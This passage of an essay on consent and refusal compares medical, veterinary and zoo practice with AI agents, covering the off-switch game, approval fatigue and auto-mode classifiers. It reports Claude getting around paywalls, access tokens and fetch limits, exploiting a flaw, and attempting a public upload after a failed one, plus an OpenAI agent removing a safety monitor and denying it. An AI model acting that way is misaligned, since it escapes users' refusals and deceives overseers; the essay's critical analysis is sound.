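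Doctors have tried to make these judgements more consistent. *Ethical Framework to Guide Decisions of Treatment Over Objection* (Fischkoff, Prager and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-question method for patients who lack capacity. In *Treatment Over Objection*, Howland and Cinderella (2024) compare two cases. They favour overriding the refusal where treatment is urgent, fits the patient's earlier wishes and would address the likely cause of the incapacity. They oppose it where treatment isn't urgent, would be hard to carry out on someone who resists, and would disfigure the patient in a way that matters given their earlier statements. Treating the cause of the incapacity is an especially good reason, since the patient may then be able to make the next decision. Neither this reason nor earlier wishes can guide decisions about a dog, because a dog has never stated its wishes about treatment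 and treatment won't enable it to make the next decision.

Vets who reschedule nervous dogs show that treatment can often wait when an animal refuses it, but delay can be dangerous in an emergency. *When advance directives clash with family consent*, a proposal for end-of-life care in China and Korea, allows an emergency override only if the patient is in immediate danger of death or irreversible harm, staff have no directive from the patient that they can verify at once, and the treatment is necessary and reasonably reversible. The override is temporary and is meant to give staff time to find out what the patient wanted. An emergency may therefore justify putting someone on a ventilator without justifying every treatment the doctors would like to give later.

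Medical expertise does not guarantee good judgement about what a patient wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2 percent of the time, although poor record-keeping may explain some of the mismatch. Professional opinion about how much force is necessary also changes. *Tools for the Approach of Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* reports that clinics regularly restrained cats until a few years ago, and describes the practice as now inappropriate.

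People who decide for an animal or a patient may have interests of their own. The vet who carried on when dogs froze had other patients waiting. Relatives also have their own interests and wishes, and *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that partners can't set theirs aside entirely. Janssens cites a study in which almost a third of the proxies who thought an elderly patient would refuse gave consent anyway. Under United Nations principles quoted in *From definition to protection*, an independent authority, rather than the treating doctor alone, must approve treating an involuntary psychiatric patient without consent. The authority must be satisfied that the treatment serves the patient's health, and that the patient lacks capacity or, where national law allows this ground, is refusing unreasonably.

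Applying the argument to AI is an inference, but an agent could plausibly use it. Suppose the agent that looks after the shop owner's website finds a security flaw and asks to close the site for an hour. She says no because it is her busiest day. The agent might reason that she doesn't understand the flaw, and that a break-in could happen tonight and would be very expensive.

The agent may be right about the danger, but the argument still fails. She is a competent adult who lacks a piece of information, which the agent can give her in two sentences. The agent probably also knows more about the flaw than about what a lost hour of sales would mean to her. It also may not be disinterested, if its developers trained it to finish tasks.

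### Humans in the service of ants

The shop owner can follow an explanation of a security flaw, but an AI far more intelligent than people might have options that nobody could explain to them. Nobody can give an example, because a person could think of any option that a person can describe. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, therefore reverses the roles. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He assumes the humans are willing and asks what they could do that would count as success by the ants' own concepts.

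The story is a series of short memoirs by these humans. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to ant colonies and spear them. Some ants get eaten, and the ants would have been better off without any humans. They couldn't have ruled this out in advance, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

One remedy is to let the humans do only what the ants can recognise. Suppose a fungus is killing the colonies, and the humans have discovered how it spreads. They would be allowed to lead an infected ant away from its nest, since ants can recognise that even if they don't know the reason. They would not be allowed to develop a drug against the fungus, because nothing in an ant's life resembles a drug, and many colonies they could have saved would collapse.

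In another memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information, much as some researchers would like an AI that only answers questions. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but an ant that knows where a predator is may still be unable to escape. The humans can't explain infectious disease to the ants, and the fungus kills them again.

In the last memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if the ants understood what humans understand. Since the ants can't say what that is, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies and interprets their behaviour. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Human engineers build spaceships for them, knowing the council was divided.

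Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. An ant that could understand relativity would have to be so different from real ants that the council might learn nothing about real ants' wishes from what it wanted. The council could stop guessing and try to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but it would then be following its own idea of what is good for ants instead of the ants' idea, as it had intended.

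Ants whose humans may only inform them, or only act in familiar ways, miss out on a cure they would never have had without humans, whereas the anteater farms leave ants worse off than before. An ant that could compare these outcomes might reasonably choose the cautious humans, even though it would have to live with the fungus. Conitzer allows that people might settle for something similar, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

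Nussbaum used the council's method on her cat, who would have to change less than an ant to understand the question. Guessing someone's informed wishes seems to become less reliable the more they would have to change to be informed. The shop owner would hardly have to change to understand a security flaw, so the agent has little reason to guess what she would say when it could explain the flaw and ask her.

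Conitzer questions whether the gap between AI and people has to be as wide as the gap between people and ants. Many AI alignment researchers may have a smaller one in mind. AI might surpass people in every field, but by so little that people could still follow its reasoning with effort and help. Conitzer doubts this, because humans appeared recently, so it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of intelligence, and after a century they still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He finds it more realistic that AI will be vastly better at some things, such as speed, scale or engineering, while its understanding remains weaker than people's in other ways.

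If so, people would still understand much of what is at stake. A patient can decide whether to have an MRI scan without understanding the quantum physics behind it, by asking what the scan might find, how long it takes and whether it hurts. By contrast, nobody could describe a drug to the ants in terms they knew.

### Explanations, advisers and trials

Explanation should usually come first, and medical law offers a standard for it. Gray and colleagues trace how UK courts moved from asking what responsible doctors tell their patients to asking what a reasonable patient would want to know. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the claim of a woman whose child was injured during birth, because her doctors should have warned her that the baby's shoulders might get stuck and offered her a Caesarean. By this standard, an AI agent should tell the shop owner what a reasonable shop owner would want to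 know about a change, even if a programmer would find it too obvious to mention.

An explanation can still mislead if it comes from someone who wants the listener to agree, so the shop owner could ask a programmer she trusts to look at the agent's proposal. The studies of proxies suggest that the programmer can tell her whether the change is risky, but that she shouldn't rely on the programmer to know whether she would mind it. Gray and colleagues mention that some competent patients ask their doctor to decide for them. The shop owner could also let the programmer decide, and take the decision back whenever she liked.

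An AI system could also act as an adviser. Researchers have proposed algorithms that predict what patients who can no longer speak for themselves would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five said they would decide by the patient's best interests instead. A common view was that the proxy should keep the final decision. This guards against a bad algorithm but also lets a proxy ignore a good prediction.

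When a description isn't enough, people can sometimes try the thing out. The Norwegian horses could choose whether to wear a blanket because they knew what wearing one was like. The agent could run a new checkout for a week while keeping the old one ready, then ask the shop owner which she prefers. She would have to agree to the trial, and the agent would have to be able to undo it completely.

Trials work poorly when the harm comes late. A week-long trial of a new checkout can show that customers dislike it, but may not reveal that its tax records are wrong. Going back is also hard once staff are used to the new system. Some decisions, such as vaccinating a cat, allow no trial at all, because a vet can't remove the vaccine afterwards or let the cat briefly experience the disease it might catch next year.

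### Norms for a role instead of preferences

All these methods try to find out what someone wants, or would want with better information. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong target for a general AI assistant. In their view, people form preferences from their values and reasons, often only when someone asks. Some options are so different that a person neither prefers one nor considers them equal. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances, as when someone with few opportunities stops wanting more. Some preferences are unacceptable, such as wanting to hurt a neighbour.

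Aiming at informed preferences solves only part of this problem. An assistant can aim for the flight a traveller would choose if they knew about the layover. But someone who enters a monastery may come to want a life they would once have hated, without learning any fact that makes the new preference better informed. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the assistant must then decide which preferences count, and it can't decide that from the preferences alone.

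Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits it is unsure what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and lets them change without manipulating them. It also considers other people and may refuse to harm them.

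They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which can differ from whether they would personally enjoy it. Their ratings are then evidence about the standard the system should meet.

This approach is especially useful for decisions people don't understand. The rule that an accountant must keep clients' money separate from the firm's protects even clients who have never heard of it and have no preference about it. Likewise, a rule that agents must back up a database before altering it would protect the shop owner even if she didn't know what a backup was, and no one would have to guess what she would want if she did.

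Norms can't replace preferences altogether. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant still has to learn what each user wants, since a florist and a butcher need help with different things. They also say that an assistant should respect a person's values and not manipulate them, but they don't explain how to tell a healthy change of values from an unhealthy one. They leave much of this for society to decide, and people may not agree.

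Veterinary medicine shows that a good norm may also have little effect. New vets in the UK promise to put the health and welfare of their animal patients above all else, but what happens to an animal often depends on whether its owner consents and can pay. An AI company could likewise adopt an admirable standard for its assistant and still train the assistant to keep customers paying.

Norms also run into the problem of the ants. The colonies died of the fungus under a norm for a role, "Do only what we can recognise". People would write the rules for a far more intelligent AI in terms they understand, so they could not name options that nobody had imagined. A general rule, such as asking before doing anything that can't be undone, might still cover some of those options, but it would also block any irreversible cure that the AI couldn't explain well enough to get permission for.

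## When an AI agent should ask, proceed or stop

An AI agent that asked before every step would in theory give its user complete control, but the user would soon stop reading the questions. An agent that never asked would sometimes do things nobody wanted. Most current agents ask before some steps but not others. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people respond to one of these, its programming agent Claude Code.

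### How a coding agent asks

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before each edit or command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. If a prompt showed a command to delete a folder, for example, the user could approve it, refuse it or choose "don't ask again". A user who is watching can also press a key to interrupt the agent, which prevents further steps but doesn't restore a folder it has already deleted.

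When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to approve its actions. For these runs, Anthropic's documentation describes a manual mode that treats the lack of an answer as a refusal, denying any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it beforehand.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team users to "auto mode". A separate classifier program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems other than the user's own. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems.

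### How approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. High approval rates aren't alarming in themselves, since most commands are probably safe. If 97 commands in 100 were safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent, so the approval rate matters less than whether users refuse the unsafe commands.

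Anthropic tested this with 1,053 testers whom a research company hired for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused six of the commands it missed, and the other 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

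The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own work. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, which could explain some of the decline. And Anthropic sells the product that the study favours. Even so, people who miss six in seven dangerous commands are unlikely to be reading most of what they approve.

Reinforcement is a plausible explanation. A prompt interrupts the user's work, and clicking "approve" removes it, so each click negatively reinforces approving. Reading the command first almost never changes the outcome, so the habit of reading fades, just as a dog stops lifting its chin if nobody takes their hand away. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous and a careful check takes 15 seconds, a user has to read for about two hours to reach one dangerous command, and then has to recognise it. Anthropic's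 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

Many users go further and avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A safer way to avoid prompts is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes can do little damage, but users have to configure it for each new thing they want the agent to do.

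People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code submits for approval. Some of these rejections are probably requests for changes rather than outright refusals. But users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes the work's purpose, so they can compare it with what they wanted. When prompted about a single command, they have to judge a technical detail in the middle of something else.

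The classifier seems to do better than manual approval in real use too. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, the people using each mode may have been doing different kinds of work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with simulated attacks, and it still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had improved it.

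Even a perfect danger detector wouldn't show whether the shop owner wants a harmless change to her website. She can delegate such decisions by choosing auto mode. But auto mode is now on by default, so leaving it on is weak evidence that she meant to delegate anything.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a machine should let a person decide. In the model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

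Suppose the shop owner's agent could move her website to a cheaper host tonight. It estimates a probability of 0.8 that the move would suit her, which would be worth 10 to her. Otherwise the move would break something she relies on, and be worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent's options have these average values:

- **Act:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- **Stop:** 0.
- **Ask a perfect judge:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

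Asking is worth 4 more than acting because a perfect judge would refuse only the actions that would leave her 20 worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than acting or stopping. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is 99 percent sure that the action is good. Such a human switches the robot off only when the action would harm her, so a robot whose goal is her benefit has no reason to prevent her from doing so.

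The gain from asking can still be too small to justify an interruption. If correcting a spelling mistake on the website is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 otherwise, acting is worth 0.98 and asking a perfect judge is worth 0.99. The difference of 0.01 is probably not worth the owner's time to read the question, so the agent should correct the spelling without asking.

Real people also make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the move is good or bad. Asking her is then worth

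0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Asking is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, only when e is below one third. If her answers are no better than a coin toss, asking is worth 2.

Mistakes are rarely this symmetrical, and people who approve out of habit make almost all of theirs in one direction. If the owner refuses a good move with probability g and approves a bad one with probability b, asking is worth 8(1 − g) − 4b:

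| Who answers | Refuses a good move (g) | Approves a bad move (b) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Someone wrong a third of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| An average tester in Anthropic's study | 0.03 | 0.864 | 4.3 |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.03 | 0.95 | 3.96 |

The values for the testers are based on the assumption that they would refuse 3 percent of good moves, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse. On that assumption, asking a tester who has already seen 50 prompts is slightly worse than not asking, even before counting the interruption. Asking somebody who approves everything has the same value as acting without asking.

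### When the person is a poor judge

The argument for asking is weakest when the principal is less capable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler couldn't tell whether it was driving badly.

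They also derive a general formula. If the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then waiting is better than the best alternative by

σ²S − |μ|C.

Here S is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Someone who approves everything has an S of 0, because their answer doesn't depend on the action.

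A more capable agent could reduce the first term by understanding the owner's wishes better, which lowers σ². It could also do so by proposing actions she understands less well, which lowers S because her answers depend less on whether the action is good for her. An agent that followed this formula would therefore tend to defer less as it became more capable. In a related result, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

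Developers could try to keep an agent unsure of what its owner wants, but this makes it less useful. A robot with no idea what its owner wants cannot choose well what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty lowered its value to customers, especially when it had many options. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision. If it could learn about them in another way, it might have an incentive to disable the off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

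The game also treats the owner's answer only as information. Moving the website is worth 10 or −20 to her whether or not she agreed to it. But the patient's right to refuse surgery didn't depend on her judging surgery well, and the owner likewise has a right to decide where her website goes, even if she often decides badly.

The agent's calculation could include this right by subtracting a penalty for acting without permission. With a penalty of 5, acting would be worth −1, so the agent would ask or do nothing. But if the expected benefit of moving the site were 50 instead of 4, the agent would move it without permission, so she would have a right to refuse only when little was at stake.

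A safer rule would bar the agent from acting without permission in matters that are the owner's to decide. The agent would then compare asking, worth 8 − 12e, with doing nothing, worth 0. Asking is better if she is wrong less than two-thirds of the time. If she is wrong more often, the agent should explain the move better or leave the website where it is. The rule doesn't give the toddler control of the car, since a toddler isn't competent to decide how to get to preschool. The owner can still delegate such choices in advance.

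### Agents that got around a restriction

The robot in the off-switch game aims to benefit the human, but a real agent may behave as though only finishing the task matters. It may then treat a restriction as something to get around, although people often use restrictions to refuse in advance. For example, someone who charges for the data on their website has already refused access to anyone who hasn't paid.

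Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

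Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily judge how clear each restriction was.

When an agent's first approach fails, the user often wants it to try another. If a train is full, for example, a travel assistant should suggest a later one. But permission for one approach doesn't automatically cover the next. Anthropic describes an internal session in which an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. The upload had failed by accident, not because anyone refused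 it, but someone who lets an agent put a report on a company drive hasn't agreed to make it public.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the version of 29 October 2026. In that version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The new version also gives more guidance on controlling side effects and telling people about them.

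OpenAI wants its models to exercise judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). These aims can conflict, because a model that uses its judgement may conclude that it already knows what the user would say. According to a passage of the Spec quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model may consider how a user would respond to missing information or overlooked consequences. It can warn someone, for example, that they may later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's choice as "a decision the user has already made". An agent that is 80 percent sure the shop owner would want a new web host therefore still needs her answer.

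GPT should also support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, and report any evidence that this oversight has been compromised. It must not get around a prohibition by acting indirectly or delegating the forbidden action. Unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, it should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. That last rule would help in cases like those Anthropic reported, where a model acted on real websites during evaluations.

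Mowshowitz approves of the section on oversight but thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what GPT should do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz also objects that users can now override the guidance on side effects, which used to have the Spec's highest level of authority. This may make little practical difference, since users could already change much of what that guidance covered.

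OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the company reported a week before the new version appeared that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Spec is good evidence of OpenAI's aims, but the shop owner can't rely on it to predict what an agent will do.

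### Reorganising someone's finances

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to sort out her personal finances. She has £14,000 in a current account that pays no interest, £6,000 of credit-card debt, an old bank account she pays her rent from, a pension from a former job and 11 subscriptions. The work takes the agent 60 actions. In 45 of them it only reads statements or compares prices, in nine it rearranges her bank accounts, and in four it cancels subscriptions. In the other two, it pays off the card and transfers the pension to a new provider.

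If the agent asked about every action, she would probably be clicking without reading by the time it reached the pension. The following procedure borrows start and stop signals from animal training and adds what the findings on approval suggest. It is an inference from dogs and programmers to a different task, and nobody has tested it:

1. **She sets limits.** The current account must never fall below £3,000, and the agent may not borrow or pay anyone she hasn't paid before. At this stage it can read her accounts but not move money.
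2. **The agent sorts the work by how hard it is to undo.** It reads and compares without asking. It groups the changes to her bank accounts and the cancelled subscriptions, so that she can approve each group together. The card payment and the pension transfer each need their own approval.
3. **It shows her a plan.** Each line says what would change, what it would cost, whether she could reverse it and what would happen if she did nothing. She can cross out any line and keep the others, so she doesn't have to accept the pension transfer to get her card paid off.
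4. **She gives the start signal.** When she is ready, she types what she wants, such as "pay £6,000 off the card". This is harder to do by reflex than clicking a button. The agent doesn't press her for an answer, and it treats silence as a no. Her permission covers only what the plan listed, and it expires that evening.
5. **She can stop at any time.** After a single word from her, the agent starts nothing new. It tells her what it has finished, what is still under way and what it hasn't begun. It doesn't reverse anything unless she asks, because a reversal is another change to her money.
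6. **The agent treats a restriction as a stop.** If the bank refuses a large transfer, the agent reports this to her. It doesn't split the transfer into smaller ones that the bank would accept.
7. **It waits before doing anything permanent.** Two days pass between her approval of the pension transfer and the transfer itself, and the agent asks her to confirm it at the end.

This way she gives five answers instead of 60: one for each group, one for the card and two for the pension. She could first practise with a single pound, much as dogs practise their signals during grooming. The agent would move the pound to a savings account, and she would say stop before the agent moved it back.

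Suppose the old pension guarantees her an income, and she can't get this guarantee back once she leaves. The agent estimates a 95 percent chance that the transfer would leave her £2,000 better off and a 5 percent chance of leaving her £30,000 worse off. Transferring without asking is worth £1,900 − £1,500 = £400 on average. If she has probability e of refusing a good transfer and the same probability of approving a bad one, asking is worth £1,900 − £3,400e on average.

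If she doesn't understand the guarantee and is wrong 40 percent of the time, asking is worth £540, only £140 more than acting without her. If an explanation reduces her errors to 10 percent, asking is worth £1,560, so the explanation adds £1,020. Even if an independent adviser charged £500 to give the explanation, she would still be better off on average.

In these averages, one loss of £30,000 counts as much as fifteen gains of £2,000. She may disagree if the loss would mean giving up her home, which is another reason the decision has to be hers.

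### When stopping comes too late

Some features of animals' start and stop signals work well for this task, while others don't:

| In cooperative care | In the finance task | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The animal begins each round | She starts each group of changes | Yes |
| Observers can agree on whether the animal gave the signal | A record shows what she typed and when | Yes |
| The animal can refuse and still get its reward | She can refuse one change and keep the others | Yes, if the agent offers them separately |
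| The animal keeps renewing its yes by holding still | One approval covers a group of changes until that evening | Partly |
| Lifting the chin ends the handling | Her stop prevents new steps, but a payment may already have gone | Partly |
| The animal feels what the handler is doing | She may not notice a mistake for months | No |
| Most handling leaves little to undo | A transferred pension may never come back | No |

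Tasks that an agent can't safely leave half finished are especially difficult. Suppose an agent closes a user's old bank account, and she tells it to stop before it has set up her rent payments from the new one. If it stops immediately, her rent goes unpaid, which is worse than if it had finished the task or never started.

A different order avoids most of this risk. The agent sets up the rent payment from the new account, cancels the payment from the old one, and closes the old account only after the rent has gone through once. Both payments are still active for a moment, and a stop at that point could make her pay twice. The agent should therefore treat the setup and the cancellation as a single step, and warn her in the plan that a stop will take effect only after both are done.

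An agent could misuse this exception by calling an hour's work a single step. To prevent that, the plan should list every step she can't interrupt and how long it lasts. She loses very little control if switching the rent payment takes ten seconds, but if it takes an hour, the agent should look for a safe place to pause.

The card payment takes only a moment, so any useful chance to change her mind has to come beforehand. At 24 percent interest a year, waiting one day to pay off £6,000 costs her about £4, which is cheap if it gives her time to notice a mistake. But if the bank will charge her a large late fee tonight, a compulsory delay could cost more than the mistakes it prevents, so she should be able to waive the delay.

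She might be able to transfer a small part of the pension first, if both providers allow it. That would show whether the money arrives safely and whether the new provider answers the phone, but she wouldn't find out what it is like to be 75 without the guaranteed income until it was too late to reverse the transfer.

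## Who can make a refusal count

Dogs in the Vienna trial could step off their mats to signal "stop", but when they did, most of their owners did nothing and the examination went on. The signal works only if the person who sees it chooses to stop. The shop owner who types "stop" likewise depends on her AI agent to stop.

A keeper also controls almost all the conditions in which an animal gives its signal. She decides how much of its food depends on training, how big its pen is and whether it has anywhere to go when it walks away. She also decides which questions to ask. The Norwegian horses could ask for a blanket, but they had no symbol for a different field or a day without a rider. Their handlers could respect every answer about blankets and still make all the other decisions themselves.

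### A barrier between keeper and elephant

Zoo keepers traditionally worked in the same space as their elephants, an arrangement called free contact, and usually carried a bullhook, a rod with a metal point and a hook. An elephant can kill a person in seconds, so a keeper standing beside one can hardly let it ignore instructions and may punish it for refusing.

Protected contact puts a barrier between the keeper and the elephant. Gail Laule, the consultant who advocated reward-based training in 2002, helped develop it around 1990. To trim a nail, the keeper stands outside the bars and holds out a target. The elephant walks over, puts its foot through an opening and gets food while the keeper files the nail. If the elephant takes its foot back and leaves, the keeper can't follow and can only wait, call again or offer something better.

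The elephant's refusal now works even if the keeper is impatient. It also puts nobody in danger, so the keeper has less reason to punish it. Foot disease can kill a captive elephant, so the keeper needs the animal to come back and therefore has a reason to make the sessions pleasant.

Even with a barrier, the keeper can still hold back food or shut the elephant in a small stall, and in an emergency a vet can dart it through the bars. Zoos adopted barriers largely to protect staff. In 2011, the Association of Zoos and Aquariums (AZA), the main accrediting body in the United States, decided to require barriers or restraints for most elephant work, with the stated purpose of protecting keepers.

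Software can have barriers too, though the comparison is an inference. If the shop owner's agent decides how to respond when she says "stop", she depends on its cooperation. If her bank rejects any transfer above £500 that she hasn't confirmed with the bank herself, the agent can't make an unconfirmed transfer of that size, whatever it concludes about her wishes. The limit protects her only if the agent can't get around it, and Claude has got around restrictions on real websites. Agents are also becoming more capable, while keepers don't get stronger every year, so a software barrier may stop working sooner than the elephant's.

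### Who checks on keepers

The AZA sends inspectors to each zoo, many of them professionals from other zoos, and a commission then decides whether to accredit it for the next five years. Government inspectors also visit American zoos to enforce the Animal Welfare Act, which sets minimum standards. A zoo that loses its AZA accreditation can stay open if it still complies with the law.

In their guidelines for European zoos, Heidenreich and colleagues say all training should clearly benefit the animal's welfare and should not disrupt its normal social behaviour. They recommend that zoos adopt a written training policy, keep records and train openly so colleagues can see what is happening. They also say vets should give keepers enough notice to prepare an animal for treatment.

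A rule that training must benefit the animal doesn't give the animal a veto. One basic exercise in the guidelines teaches an animal to walk from one room to another so that a keeper can close the door behind it. Heidenreich and colleagues also encourage marketing departments to work with keepers on training that serves marketing goals. That training may also benefit the animal, but the zoo has an interest in believing that it does.

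Inspectors can easily see whether an elephant enclosure has a barrier. It is much harder for them to find out whether a keeper stops when a sea lion turns its head away, because they see few training sessions and no sea lion can report a bad one. Each way of protecting a refusal also leaves somebody able to remove the protection:

| What makes the animal's refusal count | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
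| The keeper chooses to stop | The keeper, at any moment |
| A barrier keeps the keeper out of reach | The zoo's managers |
| Accreditation requires the barrier | The accrediting body, or a zoo that gives up its accreditation |
| The law requires the barrier | The legislature |

The protection gets harder to remove further down the table, but animals have no say at any level. An owner's consent doesn't change this, since it mainly protects the owner.

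### Why a kind master is still a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have responded by asking how to make sure that a very powerful AI would be kind. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that kindness would not solve the problem, because even a kind owner has power over a pet.

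Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, which means that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. It doesn't have to use this power. The argument has three premises:

1. People are free only if nobody is able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
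2. A superintelligent AI, one that greatly exceeds people in almost every field, would be able to, because it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. A kind AI might never want to harm people, but it would still have that power.

It follows that people living alongside such an AI would be unfree, however well it treated them. Sparrow concludes that if AI research may really lead to superintelligence, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to stop the research.

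Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest it. The AI could instead ask people what they want and then do it, much as civil servants carry out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this but thinks listening is not enough, because people could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government whose reasons they reject.

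Developers might also try to guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people. Sparrow thinks people would still be dependent on what it wants. To preserve their freedom, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against them, perhaps because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might be slightly wrong from the start and nobody could correct it.

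Pettit's eyeball test is a practical test of freedom based on whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would fail it with a superintelligent AI and would try to please it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them. That would also make it harder for the AI to learn what people want. They might approve only because they were afraid of losing something, just as a hungry dog might rest its chin on a towel only because it was afraid of losing food.

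### Institutions that check power

Sparrow's second premise is the easiest to dispute. A police force could lock up any one person in a town, and that person couldn't stop it. On Pettit's account, the residents can still be free, because judges, journalists and voters can challenge what the police do. The police also need thousands of people to cooperate, including their own officers, and these people can refuse. A power can therefore be much stronger than any individual and still be subject to checks.

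The same might be true of AI. A very capable system might still need people to run its power stations and replace its chips, or several separate systems might monitor one another. Sparrow adopts the assumption that such a system could get past every check from other writers on superintelligence, and calls it an article of faith among them. If the assumption is wrong, people could live with very capable AI and remain free.

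Institutions can check power only while they depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. If AI agents did the work of police officers, clerks and power-station engineers, a government or company that controlled the agents would need far fewer people to cooperate. This check could disappear even if every agent did exactly as it was told. Using some AI systems to monitor others would help only if people could tell whether the monitoring worked.

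Another reply is that people sometimes accept being in someone else's power. A patient under anaesthetic can't refuse anything the surgeon does, but she agreed to this beforehand, it lasts two hours, other people are in the room and she can sue if something goes wrong. A person who depended on a superintelligent AI might also have agreed to the arrangement, but if Sparrow is right about the AI's power, she couldn't end it or hold the AI to account. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, but says they should regard this as a threat, not a promise. People facing something like the fungus that killed the ants might reasonably agree.

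Kindness also matters more than Sparrow allows. A dog with a gentle owner and a dog with a cruel one are equally unfree by Pettit's definition, but their lives are very different. Sparrow calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction, but that doesn't follow from the premises. If somebody builds a superintelligence anyway, a friendly one would be far better than an unfriendly one. Sparrow does show that a kind AI can leave people unfree, and that they would need a way to overrule it in addition to its kindness.

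### Advantages that people have over animals

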